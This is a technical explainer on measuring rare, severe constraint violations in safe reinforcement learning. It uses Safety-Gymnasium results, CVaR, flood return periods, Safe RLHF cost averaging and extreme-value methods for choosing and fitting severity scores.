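# Measuring rare severe violations in safe reinforcement learning when average cost looks acceptable

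## Background: costs, budgets and rare events

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep its cost low, where cost is some measure of danger or damage. Researchers usually judge a trained agent by its average cost over a set of test runs, which can look acceptable even when a few runs go disastrously wrong. Estimating how often such runs will occur requires statistical tools that hydrologists and engineers developed to study floods and material failure.

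### A robot, its costs and its budget

A simulated task can introduce the vocabulary. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) presented it as part of Safety Gym, a set of robot environments from OpenAI that *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later rebuilt and extended. A small robot drives across a flat floor towards a goal. When it arrives, the goal moves to a new random place and the robot sets off again. The floor also has hazards, which are circles that the robot can drive through but should avoid. The easier of the two versions with hazards has eight of them, according to the task's online documentation (Safety-Gymnasium, *Goal*).

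At each small time step of the simulation, the robot reads its sensors and drives and turns in response, and the simulator returns a reward and a cost. The reward is positive if the robot has moved closer to the goal and negative if it has moved away, with a bonus for arriving. The cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions, in this case a neural network. It changes during training but stays fixed during testing.

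An episode is one run of the policy, from a reset to termination or the 1,000-step time limit. Each reset randomizes the layout, so the same policy can face an open floor in one episode and a goal surrounded by hazards in the next. The episode cost is the sum of the costs at each step and ranges from 0 to 1,000. If the robot clips the edge of one hazard for 12 steps and later crosses another for 30, the episode cost is 42.

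The budget, written d, is the limit that the designer sets on episode cost. Ray and colleagues used d = 25, which allows the robot to spend 2.5% of its time in hazards, and *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) still uses the same figure. The budget does not limit the cost of any single step, and most of the field applies it only to the average across episodes.

### The constraint and the multiplier

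The formal version of the task is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, and a reward for each move. The constrained kind, whose standard reference is Eitan Altman's book of 1999, adds a cost for each move and a limit on the total. Write R for the total reward in an episode (the return) and C for the episode cost. The problem is then:

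maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d

E is the expected value, the average over infinitely many episodes with random layouts. Some formulations of the problem, including the one by Ji and colleagues, use a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, but test results normally use the undiscounted sum.

A budget states the safety requirement directly and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty. A designer could instead choose a fixed penalty and subtract it from the reward for each step in a hazard, but Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance what size of penalty corresponds to the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

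The usual way to find this policy is with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that sets the penalty per unit of cost. In practice, the algorithm alternates between updating the policy to maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) at the current λ and updating λ to minimise the same expression. In the simplest version, the new λ equals the old λ plus a small step size times (average cost − d), with a floor at zero. With a step size of 0.01 and a budget d of 25, an average cost of 40 raises λ by 0.15 and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.10. This is why λ tends to rise while the policy violates the constraint and fall otherwise, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

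This update uses only the average cost to measure safety. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, although each of those ten episodes costs four times the budget. A second policy that cost exactly 10 in every episode would have the same mean, so the multiplier would update the same way for both. Tetteh and Fleming also point out that when the policy is a neural network, a multiplier doesn't guarantee that even the mean stays within budget, because it only influences training.

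Other well-known algorithms have the same limitation. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews Lagrangian methods, constrained policy optimization (which enforces the limit approximately at every policy update), and FOCOPS, a faster related method. It concludes, "All of them constrain an expectation." Researchers have also built methods that constrain the worst episodes, but constraining expected cost remains standard.

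### Describing all the episodes, not just the average

The distribution of episode cost gives the probability of every possible value. Suppose, purely to fix the terms, that some policy's distribution were known exactly and that its upper end looked like this:

| Episode cost above | Episodes per 1,000 | Exceedance probability | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 episodes |
| 100 | 20 | 0.02 | 50 episodes |
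| 200 | 4 | 0.004 | 250 episodes |
| 400 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 episodes |

The exceedance probability of a cost level is the probability that an episode's cost exceeds it. For a level of 200, it is 0.004. A quantile is the reverse, the cost level that corresponds to a given probability. The 0.98 quantile is the cost that 98% of episodes do not exceed, which here is 100.

The return period is the average number of episodes between exceedances, and equals one divided by the exceedance probability. A cost above 200 has a return period of 250 episodes. Conversely, the 250-episode return level is the cost that the policy exceeds once in 250 episodes on average, which here is 200. A return level is a quantile; for example, the 250-episode level is the 0.996 quantile.

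Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, so CVaR at 0.1 averages the worst tenth. Some authors call this CVaR at 0.9, after the fraction left out. If F⁻¹(u) is the u quantile of episode cost, CVaR at α is the integral of F⁻¹(u) from u = 1 − α to u = 1, divided by α. With 100 test episodes, the estimate of CVaR at 0.1 is the average of the ten largest costs. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, CVaR at 0.1 is 100, ten times the mean.

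CVaR is more informative than the mean, but it is still an average over the worst episodes, so it can hide a rare extreme among them. For example, a policy might have zero cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 1,000 in the remaining one, which the robot spends entirely inside hazards. Its mean cost is 10 and its CVaR at 0.1 is 100, the same as for the earlier policy. However, the exceedance probability at a cost of 500 is 0.01 for this policy and zero for the earlier one. Measuring the risk of a single ruinous episode therefore requires the exceedance probability at a ruinous cost level.

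All these definitions also apply to other numbers from an episode, such as the peak force of a collision. "Severity score" is the general name for whichever number is under study.

### The 100-year flood

Return periods come from the study of rivers. *Hundred years of return period* (Volpi, Fiori and colleagues, 2015) traces the concept to a paper Fuller published in 1914, when statistical flood analysis was beginning in the United States. The best-known example is the 100-year flood. According to the US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, the US government based its National Flood Insurance Program in the 1960s on the river flow that has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded in any given year. The flood is named for its return period, which is one divided by that probability, or 100 years.

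A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, whatever happened the year before. The name can mislead people into thinking that such a flood comes once a century, on schedule, and that a town flooded last year is safe for the next 99. In 1,000 years of records, hydrologists would expect about ten such floods, with 15 years or fewer between some of them and 150 or more between others. On the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between floods above the 10-year level averaged about ten years over a 98-year period, but ranged from 4 to 28. The hydrologist Richard Vogel says in Earth Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* that return periods give many people a false sense of security, partly because they mistake an average for an absolute. USGS now prefers to quote the annual exceedance probability.

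The same arithmetic applies to episodes. If episodes are independent and each has exceedance probability p, the first exceedance falls on episode t with probability (1 − p)^(t−1) × p, because the t − 1 episodes before it must have none. The mean of t is 1/p, the return period. The chance of at least one exceedance in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, this is 26% for n = 30, which is also the USGS figure for a house on the 100-year floodplain over a 30-year mortgage. For n = 100, the return period, it is 63%. That leaves more than one chance in three of no exceedance in 100 episodes, and there is about one chance in four of two or more. The probability that the first exceedance has occurred reaches 50% by the 69th episode.

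These figures assume that the process is stationary, meaning that the probabilities stay the same over time, and that the events are independent. Volpi and colleagues prove that the average gap between exceedances in a stationary process is 1/p even when one event makes another more likely, so independence matters less than hydrologists had supposed. Dependence does change how the gaps vary around that average, and therefore the chance of at least one exceedance in a given stretch of time.

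A simulator that draws a fresh layout at every reset and runs a fixed policy satisfies both assumptions better than any river does. A deployed robot may not satisfy them. Dams and new housing change what counts as a 100-year flood, and a rearranged floor or a retrained policy would likewise change the robot's return period from the one measured last month.

### Events rarer than the record

Hydrologists rarely have a century of data for a river, so they estimate the size of a 100-year flood from shorter records. According to USGS's *100 year flood*, the analysis needs at least ten years of records, and hydrologists trust a result from 30 years more than one from ten. Estimates from such short records are imprecise. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS is 90% sure that the 100-year flood corresponds to a flow between 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet per second.

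Such extrapolation is based on extreme value statistics, which models the largest or smallest values a process produces rather than its typical ones. The field grew out of practical problems in engineering, hydrology and insurance. Leonard Tippett came to it by studying cotton thread, whose strength depends on its weakest fibre, and Emil Gumbel organized the theory in a 1958 book. One branch fits a two-parameter family, the generalized Pareto distribution, only to the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold.

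Someone testing a policy has much the same problem as the hydrologist with the short record. Tetteh and Fleming run 100 test episodes for each policy. If costs above 400 have a return period of 1,000 episodes, as in the table above, a test of that length has a 90% chance of containing none. Yet a robot that ran 500 episodes a day would produce one every two days on average. What can an evaluator learn from N test episodes about events rarer than one in N?

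## What an average cost does not show

The policy described earlier, which costs 100 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest, has a mean cost of 10, well within a budget of 25. A policy could do much worse and still meet that budget. If episode costs cannot be negative, up to a quarter of episodes could cost 100 or more without the mean exceeding 25.

### What a mean of 25 allows

Markov's inequality limits how often a large cost can occur. If C is a non-negative episode cost and c is any positive level, then:

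P(C ≥ c) ≤ E[C] / c

Because episode costs are never negative, the fraction of episodes that cost c or more can be at most the mean divided by c. With a mean of 25, at most 5% of episodes can cost 500 or more, and at most 2.5% can cost the maximum of 1,000. A policy can reach these limits. If it costs 500 in one episode out of 20 and nothing in the rest, its mean is exactly 25, and it satisfies the constraint even though the high-cost episodes are at twenty times the budget.

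Tightening the budget on mean cost is an inefficient way to limit rare events. To guarantee from the mean alone that costs of 500 or more occur at most once in 10,000 episodes, the mean would have to be 0.05 or less, which is equivalent to one time step in a hazard every 20 episodes.

CVaR has a similar limit. The mean is a weighted sum of the worst tenth of episodes and the rest:

E[C] = 0.1 × (CVaR at 0.1) + 0.9 × (average cost of the other episodes)

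Because episode costs cannot be negative, CVaR at 0.1, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, is at most ten times the overall mean. With a mean of 25, CVaR can be as high as 250. Dividing the ratio of CVaR to the mean by ten gives the worst tenth's share of total cost. That share ranges from 10% when every episode costs the same (a ratio of 1) to 100% when all the cost falls in the worst tenth (a ratio of 10).

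### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

To find out what trained policies do in practice, Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium: CPO (constrained policy optimization), FOCOPS, and Lagrangian versions of the general-purpose algorithms PPO, TRPO and SAC. The tasks were PointGoal1, which has the eight hazards described earlier; PointGoal2, a harder version of it; and PointButton1, in which the robot has to press the correct button. The budget was 25 throughout.

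They ran the final policy from each training run for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, with the random variation in the policy's actions turned off. They computed the mean cost and CVaR at 0.1 for each run, then averaged each measure over the one to four runs in each row. The last column below follows from their figures by the arithmetic above.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR ÷ budget | Share of cost in worst tenth |
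|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 73% |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 89% |
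| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 45% |

In every row, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes (the CVaR) is between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. However, the mean cost over all episodes would be enough to reject eight of the nine rows, because it exceeds the budget of 25. The exception is CPO on PointGoal1, which has a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139.

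In a later experiment in the same study, two more policies had an acceptable mean cost but an unacceptable tail cost. Both were on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean of 8 and a CVaR of 76. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204.

For OQ-SAC, the reported ratio of mean cost in the worst tenth of episodes to mean cost over all episodes is 10.2. This ratio cannot exceed ten, so the excess must come from rounding. The table would show a mean of 20.4 as 20, and 204 divided by 20.4 is exactly ten. Allowing for rounding in both figures, the true ratio is at least 9.9, so practically all of the cost on this task fell in the worst tenth of episodes. For SAC-Lagrangian, the ratio is 9.5, so about 95% of the cost fell in the worst tenth.

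All three of these policies barely did their tasks. CPO's return on PointGoal1 was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms, and both returns on PointPush1 were about zero. The policies that did well on PointGoal1 spread their cost over many episodes, so the mean was enough to detect their violations. The study is therefore good evidence that tails are large in these tasks, but weaker evidence that useful policies often have an acceptable mean cost and a bad tail.

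It can be hard to tell whether an agent has a low cost because it acts safely or because it does little. Tetteh and Fleming's *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a related study of simulated driving, counts violations (episodes with a cost above 25) and catastrophes (episodes with a cost above 100). In the densest traffic, PPO-Lagrangian had violations in 39.2% of episodes and catastrophes in 31.6%, so about four in five violations were catastrophes. Adding a reward from an image-recognition model reduced these figures to 26.0% and 19.4%. But the share of episodes with zero cost and a very low return rose from 5.2% to 28.6%, so some of the improvement may have come from cars that drove less.

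### When the tail came under control

Tetteh and Fleming also asked whether better training could bring the tail of the cost distribution within budget without sharply reducing the return. They compared four navigation tasks with four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated robot learns to run and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it exceeds a speed limit.

On the four locomotion tasks, OQ-SAC kept CVaR at 0.1 within 25 in every training run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the other, where the remaining run reached 28.3. Ordinary algorithms could also keep CVaR this low. SAC-Lagrangian had a CVaR of 597 on HalfCheetah when trained with the usual budget, but a CVaR of zero in a single run with a target mean of 10.

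No method succeeded on any of the four navigation tasks, and CVaR ranged from 76 to 475. In a separate set of 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including some that target the tail directly. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130.

OQ-SAC's results suggest that a tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. On the running tasks HalfCheetah and Walker2d, it stayed within budget in 100% and 99.5% of episodes, with high returns on both. On PointButton1, only 7% of its episodes were safe, although some of those had high returns. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had returns near zero. The difference is plausibly that a runner can hold its speed just under the limit in every episode, whereas a navigating robot may be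 given a layout with hazards between it and the goal.

Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that the comparison cannot establish that explanation. Every locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the tail, and no navigation task did, so any other difference between the two groups could be responsible. They tried to separate the factors by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27 while its CVaR rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16, the return fell to 6.8 and CVaR reached 397. But each setting had only one training run, no run was safe, and the result for two hazards did not fit the pattern.

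The fraction of episodes that stay within budget cannot replace a measure of how far the others exceed it. The two-hazard policy stayed within budget in 94 of its 100 test episodes, yet its CVaR, the mean cost of its ten worst episodes, was 116. Those ten episodes cost 1,162 in total, and the four that were within budget account for at most 100 of that. The other six therefore averaged at least 177, about seven times the budget.

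A good CVaR at 0.1 does not rule out much rarer severe events either. A policy with a CVaR of exactly 25 passes Tetteh and Fleming's tail test. Its worst tenth of episodes contributes 2.5 to the mean, all of which could come from a cost of 1,000 once in 400 episodes. An event with a cost of 1,000 that occurs on average once in 10,000 episodes would add 0.1 to the mean and at most 1 to CVaR at 0.1, and a test of 100 episodes would have only a 1% chance of including it.

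### A lower mean with more violations

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found that choosing between two methods by mean cost can favour the one that exceeds its budget more often. They studied policies that adapt to an unfamiliar task without changing their network weights, by using the record of their earlier episodes as an input.

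Kwon and colleagues compared an existing method, Safe AD, with their own, A-Lag. A-Lag uses a multiplier that makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and the multiplier rises after an episode goes over budget. Two of their five environments were running tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, with a speed limit that the policy could not observe. Each deployment lasted ten episodes and had its own budget, chosen at random between 0 and 15.

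On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD (3.59 against 3.70) but went over budget more often (in 15.8% of episodes against 12.3%). The difference in mean cost is too small to rely on, because its 95% interval includes zero and A-Lag had the higher cost in one of the three training runs. It is safer to conclude that the two methods had about the same mean cost but went over budget at different rates.

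Ant provides a cleaner comparison, between A-Lag and the same trained network with the multiplier fixed at zero. Fixing the multiplier at zero lowered the mean cost from 4.08 to 3.54 but raised the share of episodes over budget from 18.4% to 21.0%. The 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero.

The frequency of violations can mislead too. Kwon and colleagues also report the excess cost, which is the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget B, counting episodes within budget as zero. It is the product of two quantities:

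E[max(0, C − B)] = P(C > B) × E[C − B | C > B]

Excess cost depends on how often violations happen and how large they are. On Ant, A-Lag went over budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%, but A-Lag's violations averaged about 12 and Safe AD's about 6, so the two methods had nearly the same excess cost, about 2.2. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag's violations were more frequent than Safe AD's but smaller, about 13 against 20. These are common violations of small budgets, far from rare disasters, but they show that neither the mean nor the violation rate determines how severe the bad episodes are.

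### Expected cost in language-model training

Researchers who train language models have run into the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is the language model, an episode is one response to a prompt, and a second network trained on human preferences supplies the reward. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a cost model, which scores how harmful each response is. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold.

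Some costs can be negative. Often, a score above zero means that a response is unsafe and a score below zero means that it is safe. Markov's inequality does not apply to such costs, and very safe responses can cancel out unsafe ones in the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, one response scores −10 and another scores 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a threshold of zero, but the second response is still unsafe.

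They also produced the effect in training, starting with a model whose average cost was already below the threshold although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the constraint on average cost did not make it safer. They then replaced each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging, so that every safe response counted as zero, and the number of unsafe responses fell. This is still a constraint on an average, but an average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if all of them are zero.

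In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that expected cost gives no guarantee about the tail. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, compares the model's whole cost distribution with a reference model's, quantile by quantile, and lets the designer weight some quantiles more than others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with seven different weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF.

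The version that put all the weight on the worst tenth of responses had a lower cost in that tenth than Safe RLHF, and 97% of its responses were safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF. But its average cost was higher, so a comparison of average costs would have ranked Safe RLHF as the safer model.

The evidence is limited because two of the seven weightings produced slightly fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, and safety was judged by the same cost model used in training. When Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a separate judge on a set of adversarial prompts, the worst-tenth version won 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF won 24.9%, with the rest tied. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

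### The case for the mean

Constraining the mean cost is standard, and it is the right choice when harm adds up linearly and the cost measures that harm. Suppose a delivery robot's cost is the amount of brake pad it wears away on a trip. Over 10,000 trips, the total wear will be close to 10,000 times the mean, whether it accumulates evenly or in a few bad trips, so the owner, who pays for new pads, needs only the mean. A limit on the worst tenth of trips would make the robot give up reward to avoid trips that do no more harm than their cost indicates.

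The mean is also easier to optimise. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of expected cost partly to its having the same mathematical form as expected reward. An algorithm can estimate both in the same way. The expected cost from the current state is the cost of the next step plus the expected cost from the state that follows.

*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) explains that a limit on the probability of a large total cannot be broken down this way. For example, a robot with a budget of 25 might reach the edge of a hazard that takes 15 steps to cross. If its cost so far is 5, it can cross and stay within budget, but if its cost so far is 24, it cannot. Its position and surroundings are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has to include the cost so far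 in the state, which makes the problem larger.

Requiring every episode to be safe also creates difficulties. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) chose to constrain the average cost of a language model's responses. They argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle, because the optimiser would have to concentrate on the worst violation it could find. Their proven guarantee therefore applies to the average and not to any individual response. Even Peng and colleagues, who want every response to be safe, describe finding such a model as "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)".

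Finally, the mean usually takes fewer episodes to estimate than measures of rare, high costs, because every test episode contributes to it. For the policy that costs 100 in a tenth of its episodes, the standard deviation of episode cost is 30, so a test of 100 episodes measures the mean of 10 with a standard error of 3. An estimate of CVaR at 0.1 from the same test averages only the ten most costly episodes. The test would probably contain no examples from which to estimate the frequency of an event that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

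### Where the case for the mean fails

Comparing policies by average cost assumes that harm is proportional to cost. This assumption fails when one large cost is worse than many small ones with the same total. Suppose each step in a hazard costs 1, and a robot survives brief visits but burns out after 200 steps there in one episode. Policy A costs 20 in every episode. Policy B costs zero in 98% of episodes and 500 in the other 2%, so its mean is 10. B has the lower mean, but it destroys a robot every 50 episodes on average, while A never destroys one.

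The problem here is averaging the wrong quantity. If the evaluator instead scores each episode as 1 when the robot burns out and 0 otherwise, the mean score is the probability of losing a robot, which is 0.02 for B and 0 for A.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea in its training constraint. In an episode with T + 1 time steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1), where δ is the acceptable probability of a violation. Without discounting, these costs add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If their expected total is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and by Markov's inequality the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ.

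A policy can fail this constraint even when its probability of a violation is below δ. For example, a policy that has 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of 1,000, and none in the rest, averages 0.1 unsafe steps per episode. It would fail at δ = 0.01, although its probability of a violation is only 0.001. With a well-chosen cost, a constraint on the mean can thus protect against rare violations, though it also rejects some policies that are safe enough.

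Averaging also lets a good result in one episode offset a bad one in another. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* points out that a policy can meet its limit by never violating in easy scenarios and violating often in a hard one. The study's limit is a 5% violation rate, so if there were 20 equally likely scenarios, a policy could meet it while violating every time in one and never in the others. Anyone who has to operate in that one scenario gets no benefit from the other 19. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) similarly notes that when AI agents have a budget for each request, limiting expected cost does not ensure that every request stays within its budget.

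The mean is no longer easy to estimate when most of it comes from rare episodes. Consider a policy that has a cost of 1,000 in 3% of episodes and zero in the rest. Its true mean is 30, which is over budget. But a test of 100 episodes has a 42% chance of including at most two of the bad ones, which would give a measured mean of 20 or less. A policy with a cost of exactly 30 in every episode would always fail the same test.

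Even a perfectly measured mean cannot show differences in severity that the cost does not record. In the navigation tasks, each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1, whether the robot is moving slowly along its edge or driving through the middle at full speed. If speed determines the damage, neither the mean nor the CVaR of that cost will show how severe the damage was.

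## Choosing a severity score and running the test episodes

Rare-event statistics require a single severity score for each episode, and the most harmful episodes should have the highest scores. Episode cost is convenient to use as the score because benchmarks already record it, but it often doesn't rank episodes correctly by harm.

### Duration and severity

A yes-or-no cost summed over an episode, like the one in the navigation tasks, measures how long a violation lasted and not how violent it was. Suppose that a robot has to avoid pillars. In one episode it rubs gently along a pillar for 60 steps. In another it hits a pillar at full speed, touches it for two steps and is wrecked. Four possible scores for these invented episodes are:

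| Severity score | Long graze | Short crash |
|---|---|---|
| Total yes-or-no cost | 60 | 2 |
| Worst single step, yes-or-no cost | 1 | 1 |
| Peak contact force | 5 newtons | 400 newtons |
| Smallest time to collision | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |

The crash scores worse than the graze only on peak force. On total cost, the graze scores 30 times worse than the crash. The highest single-step cost is the same for both, because a yes-or-no cost is never above 1. Time to collision is the time until two objects would meet if they kept their current speed and direction, so it reaches zero in any collision, however gentle.

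The worst single step is more informative when the cost is graded rather than yes-or-no. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation gives a formula for hazards in which the cost is zero at the edge of the circle and grows towards the centre, while touching a pillar has a fixed cost. The software library OmniSafe has a yes-or-no setting for its costs, which is on by default according to its *Safety Gymnasium Environment*. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses both kinds. Breaking a speed limit has a yes-or-no cost, but the cost of rising above a height limit grows with the robot's height.

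The severity score can differ from the training cost. An evaluator can train a policy with a yes-or-no cost and still log forces, speeds and distances during the test. Total cost is still the right score when damage builds up with exposure, as with heat or radiation.

### Physical margins

Peak force is zero in every episode without a collision, and a good policy may go thousands of episodes without one. A margin, such as the smallest distance to a pillar or the smallest time to collision, still measures how close each episode came to a collision.

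Road-safety researchers have relied on margins for years because traffic recordings contain almost no crashes. They fit the tail of the margin's distribution and extrapolate it to the point of collision. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that researchers have recently done this with sensor data from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

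The result depends on the choice of margin. A car moving at 0.5 metres per second towards a parked car half a metre ahead has a time to collision of one second, and so does a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a parked car 30 metres ahead. The first car can stop in time by braking at 0.25 metres per second squared. The second needs to brake at 15, so it will crash if it can manage only 8.

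The brake threat number captures this difference. It measures how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the collision, relative to the hardest it can brake. It is 0 when there is no threat, and when it is above 1, braking can no longer prevent the collision. If we ignore the time the brakes take to act, it is about 0.03 for the creeping car and 1.9 for the fast one. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) requires the time to collision to stay above one second and the brake threat number to stay below 0.8 to pass.

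Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of threat measure significantly affected the collision rate they inferred. In his thesis, *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung (2017) found that a measure tied to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable extrapolated better than one tied to the collision itself. That evidence comes only from human drivers and rear-end collisions, so it may not apply to a robot moving among pillars. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, have since used the brake threat number to estimate the mean time between failures from Volvo field data.

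For many margins, smaller values are more dangerous. The simple fix is to change the sign, so that a time to collision of 0.8 seconds becomes −0.8 and a collision is at zero. Taking the reciprocal also gives the worst episodes the highest scores, but it puts a collision at infinity, which no extrapolation reaches.

Margins also miss some dangerous states. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that states which never become conflicts do not enter the tail. A car following two metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, even though the driver could do nothing if the car in front braked hard.

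One score rarely covers every kind of harm. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) measured an overtaking driver's risk of a head-on collision by the smallest time to collision with the oncoming vehicle, and the risk of hitting the vehicle being passed by the smallest time gap to that vehicle. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, run the whole analysis separately for each hazardous behaviour of a vehicle. For any score, the evaluator should set the level that counts as catastrophic before seeing the results. A margin often has a natural level, such as contact, but for a total cost someone has to work out how much exposure does unacceptable damage.

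### Ceilings

A yes-or-no cost over 1,000 steps cannot exceed 1,000, or a multiple of that if the task counts several kinds of violation at once. Ji and colleagues trained running robots with PPO and no safety constraint, and their average costs were 944 for Ant, 933 for HalfCheetah and 960 for Humanoid. These robots were above the speed limit almost all the time, so running twice as fast could hardly have raised their costs.

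A ceiling of 1,000 on the score causes trouble for a tail model, which fits a smooth curve to the largest scores and extends it beyond them. If many episodes score exactly 1,000, no smooth curve can fit that cluster. If few episodes come near the ceiling, the curve may extend past it and give a positive probability to a score of 1,200, which is impossible.

When the catastrophic level is well below the ceiling of 1,000 and few episodes reach the ceiling, the evaluator can usually fit the tail and ignore any probability the fit assigns above it. When many episodes reach the ceiling, the evaluator can count them directly, but needs a score without a ceiling, such as the highest speed in the episode, to measure how severe they were.

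Another remedy is to treat a score at the ceiling as "1,000 or more", which statisticians call censoring. *Discrete Extremes* (Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky, 2017) does this with American birth records that put quintuplets and all larger births in one category. For episode costs, however, censoring estimates what would have happened in longer episodes, which is useful only if the deployed robot will run for longer.

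### Ties and zeros

When each step has a cost of 0 or 1, episode costs are whole numbers, so many episodes have the same cost. The generalized Pareto distribution is continuous, so under that model ties should never occur.

Hitz and colleagues measured how much damage ties can do. They drew 8,000 values from a heavy-tailed continuous distribution, rounded each value down to a whole number, and used the roughly 700 values of 2 or more to estimate the probability of an event that happens about once in 10,000 draws. They repeated this 500 times. The averages were:

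| Data and model | Estimated events per 10,000 | Estimated shape (true value 0.5) | How often the 90% interval for the event's probability held the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded, continuous | 1.0 | 0.49 | 87% |
| Rounded, continuous | 79 | 8.27 | 83% |
| Rounded, continuous with a half-unit shift | 0.4 | 0.37 | 20% |
| Rounded, discrete | 1.0 | 0.49 | 86% |

The ordinary continuous fit to the rounded data overestimated the risk by a factor of almost 80. Its 83% in the last column is not reassuring, because its intervals were about 140 times as wide as those of the discrete model. The fit fails because so many values lie exactly on the threshold. A sharp spike in the fitted curve there gives those values a very high likelihood, but the curve then needs an unrealistically heavy tail to account for the rest. This fit also had a higher likelihood than the version with the half-unit shift,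 so an evaluator who chose between them by goodness of fit would have picked the worse one.

The discrete generalized Pareto distribution solves the problem by giving each whole number the probability of the interval above it. If S(x) is the probability that a continuous generalized Pareto excess is greater than x, then:

P(excess = k) = S(k) − S(k + 1), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The correction matters when the tail covers only a few whole numbers. Hitz and colleagues also fitted the number of tornadoes in severe American outbreaks, where the counts were more spread out. The discrete model gave a shape of 0.27, and the continuous one with the half-unit shift gave 0.26. Discreteness should matter even less for costs that range over hundreds of steps. The theory behind the discrete model covers only tails with no upper limit, so only simulations support using it for a cost with a ceiling.

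A model of the scores above a high threshold uses zero-cost episodes only to work out what fraction of episodes exceed the threshold. These episodes become a problem when too few others remain to fit the model. If 97% of 2,000 episodes have zero cost, only 60 remain, and in many of those the agent may have only briefly touched the edge of a hazard, which reveals little about severe violations.

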